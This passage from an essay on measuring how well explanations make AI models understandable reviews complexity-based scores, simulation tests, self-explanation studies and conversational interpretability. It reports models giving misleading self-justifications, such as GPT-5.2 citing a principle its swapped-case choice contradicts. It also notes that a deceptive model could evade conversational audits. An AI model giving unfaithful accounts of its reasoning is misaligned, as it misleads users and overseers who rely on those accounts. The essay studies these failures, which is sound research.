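An explainer in this framework may use any terms, but whoever measures the effect has to fix several other things first.

One thing that must be fixed is the subject, *p*, which has to be a definite piece of data because the formula contains *K*(*p*). If *p* is the full list of a large network's parameters, no person could know more than a tiny share of it. But someone who knows a few good rules might know most of *p* if it is a record of the network's decisions on a thousand loan applications.

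The evaluator also needs a list of phenomena. Knowledge counts as specific to *p* only if it is unrelated to everything else on this list. Suppose 200 units of a patient's memory relate to the arthritis model, and half of them also relate to bone spurs. If "bone spurs" is on the list, only 100 units are specific to the model, so her integration is tanh(1), or 0.76. If nothing on the list overlaps with her knowledge of the model, all 200 units are specific to it, so her integration is 0, and so is her understanding. The patient and the explanation are the same in both cases, so the score depends on the choice of list, much as an explanation depends on the choice of vocabulary.

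To measure compression and integration, researchers also need to know the length of what the explainee has stored. They could count bits in a simple computer program, but a neural network may store many things in the same parameters, and nobody knows how to measure this length in a person's brain.

Finally, *K* depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the shortest program. This matters little for *K*, because changing the machine changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective." Legg and Hutter had conceded that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, although the ranking of some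 simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices. Requiring a "natural" machine doesn't solve the problem. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, one could require that the machine be easy to simulate on another machine, but then someone has to choose the other machine. Since Cope and McBurney use AIXI to select their tests and a version of Legg and Hutter's formula to score them, their measure very likely has the same weakness.

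None of these choices restricts what the explainer may say or show. The evaluator makes them, and can make them once and then compare explanations expressed in quite different terms. This is an advantage over having to approve each set of terms beforehand, but the evaluator still has to make these choices.

### Scoring explanations by what they teach

Researchers can avoid the parts that nobody can compute by keeping only the performance view, which judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. This simulation test applies to a whole model rather than a single feature.

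*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) treats the model as a teacher and trains students to imitate it. Every student sees some inputs with the teacher's predictions, and some also see explanations during training, but none do at test time. The explanations were useful if the students trained with them agree with the teacher on new inputs more often than the others do. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) extends this by optimizing explanations for teaching.

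The students may be people or machines, but the score depends on the student, how it learns and how many examples it sees. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the human results in the 2020 work differed significantly from the student models' results.

Recent studies usually give the explanation directly to a capable language model, called a predictor or judge. The judge sees a question, the explained model's answer and a related question, and predicts the answer to the related question with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this method on 1,204 pairs of questions to compare explanations of three models that answered questions about passages of text. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers the judge predicted exactly, in percentage points.

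| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

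The first two rows compare words and sentences as domains, using the same models and the same method for finding influential parts of the text. Sentences worked much better. The main attraction of the approach is that Hong and Roth could establish this without a theory of what makes a domain interpretable.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. When the judge received Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models, it still gained about 18 points on average, compared with 24 when predicting Llama itself. So most of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, rather than about a particular model. Hong and Roth also tested the explanations by training student models on them. The results agreed well with the judge's for step-by-step reasoning, but agreed poorly, and were sometimes reversed,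 for explanations made from influential words and sentences.

### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients with slightly different symptoms. Each model explained its answer to the first case, and five predictors guessed its answer to the second. To compare results fairly, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

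(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the explanation recovers 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, or 30%. The models' actual results ranged from 11% to 37%.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of these explanations were "highly misleading," meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

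Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The improvement fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They reasonably see the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the explained model's inner workings. An explanation can thus be quite useful for prediction even if it contains little information about how that particular model reached its answer.

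The method also has its own domain. Most of the cases come from tables with named columns, such as age and blood pressure, and the two cases in a pair differ in at most two columns. The explainer can write anything, but an explanation gets credit only if it helps predict the effect of changing those columns. It would get no credit for revealing that a model reacted to the wording of the prompt. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cases is a design decision and that the validity of any such test depends on it.

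Results are much worse when the behavior is less orderly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behavior from realistic conversations. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min." Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 answers. When an automated investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b," Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. From experiments like this, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a specific edit would change a specific behavior, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which were true.

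The judge had three tools for reading activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None made its judgments more accurate than reading the conversation alone, and the same was true for judges from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually included references to both what the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never to a connection between them. Among the claims where the edit did matter, the causal link appeared in a natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6%. The vocabulary was already readable, so better terms would not have helped.

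Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. Strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation, but the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and these predictors relied on them when they should have ignored them. Whether the same text was a good explanation therefore depended on the explainee, as Cope and McBurney's measure would allow.

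Developers can also train models to be predictable. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a predictor's success as a training signal for a model's written reasoning. This is much like an explanation game with a machine as explainee. The training uses questions on which the model's behavior is unexpected, so the predictor has to rely on the reasoning. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this type of training gained 35 percentage points when the prompts contained planted hints, but only 2 on more general questions.

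### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a model even when they can't predict its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

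Some participants benefited, usually when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models improved far more on the same kind of test, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Improvements measured with language models are therefore weak evidence about people.

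The five-factor measure would detect some of this false confidence if it used a real test score, because a high self-report can't replace the other factors. Asking these 28 people only whether the explanations had helped would probably have missed it.

### Explanation through conversation

All these tests use a fixed explanation, although Cope and McBurney's game lets an explainer respond to the explainee. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest how a language model could do this. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model explains itself over several turns of conversation and tracks what the user knows, wants and misunderstands. It also takes the initiative, for instance by offering an unrequested clarification. The user gradually gets better at anticipating the model.

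Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then introduces an unfamiliar concept through puzzles at the right level. The model and the player don't need a complete vocabulary at the start, because the model can define a term when the player is ready for it.

Kim and colleagues propose checking the result of a conversation by asking the user to predict the model's behavior. After a conversation about which answers the model rates highly, for example, the user would guess which new answers it would rate highly. When nobody can query the model directly, they suggest measuring success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

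This approach depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say that it may miss important behavior in a deceptive model, so methods that inspect the model's internals may be better for safety audits. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while changing its activations, since a deceptive model's answers would then have to stay consistent with the evidence. Even an honest model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately.

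Evidence from simpler conversational systems is mixed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that people who could discuss explanations understood an AI system better than people with a dashboard, and trusted it more. Both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations with a language model made this worse. The suspected cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something in more detail than they do.

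*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for conversation. In the study, 42 people worked with a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals. Everyone saw graphs of how each input affected the predictions. Half could ask a language model about the graphs, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers then took this help away and tested what people had learned.

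| Measure | Conversation | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the flawed model, whose average error was 120.6, but they may have used common sense about bicycles to do it. Every group also had some help, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either kind was useful. Many participants made little use of the help, and nothing suggests that the assistant built up the picture of each user that Kim and colleagues recommend, so their idea remains largely untested.

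### What carries over to the next explainee?

Judging explanations by their effects doesn't require deciding whether a domain is interpretable in general. If a patient can predict the arthritis model's outputs after a conversation about it, the explanation worked for that patient, whether or not the terms used would suit anyone else.

For the same reason, we can infer little about the next patient from her result. Kim and colleagues describe the user as "entangled" in the method, because her replies help to determine the explanation. Even people with the same training and project will ask different questions. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on the path each conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. A hospital could test many patients and report an average, but that would evaluate the explainer rather than any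 particular explanation.

Testing everyone who receives an explanation is also often impractical. A lender can't give each rejected applicant an exam on its model, so it would have to rely on tests of other people. If it only asked applicants whether they were satisfied, it could score well by being persuasive. A test should therefore ask people for predictions the explainer has not already supplied, and compare their accuracy with their confidence.

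Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation, unlike a heatmap or a list of rules, leaves nothing for others to examine. They reply that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people could check and improve. This would help, but the summary will have readers who did not take part in the conversation. If the chess model and its student have spent an hour developing a new concept, the summary can't simply use the concept's name, and whoever writes it must again decide which terms those readers will understand.
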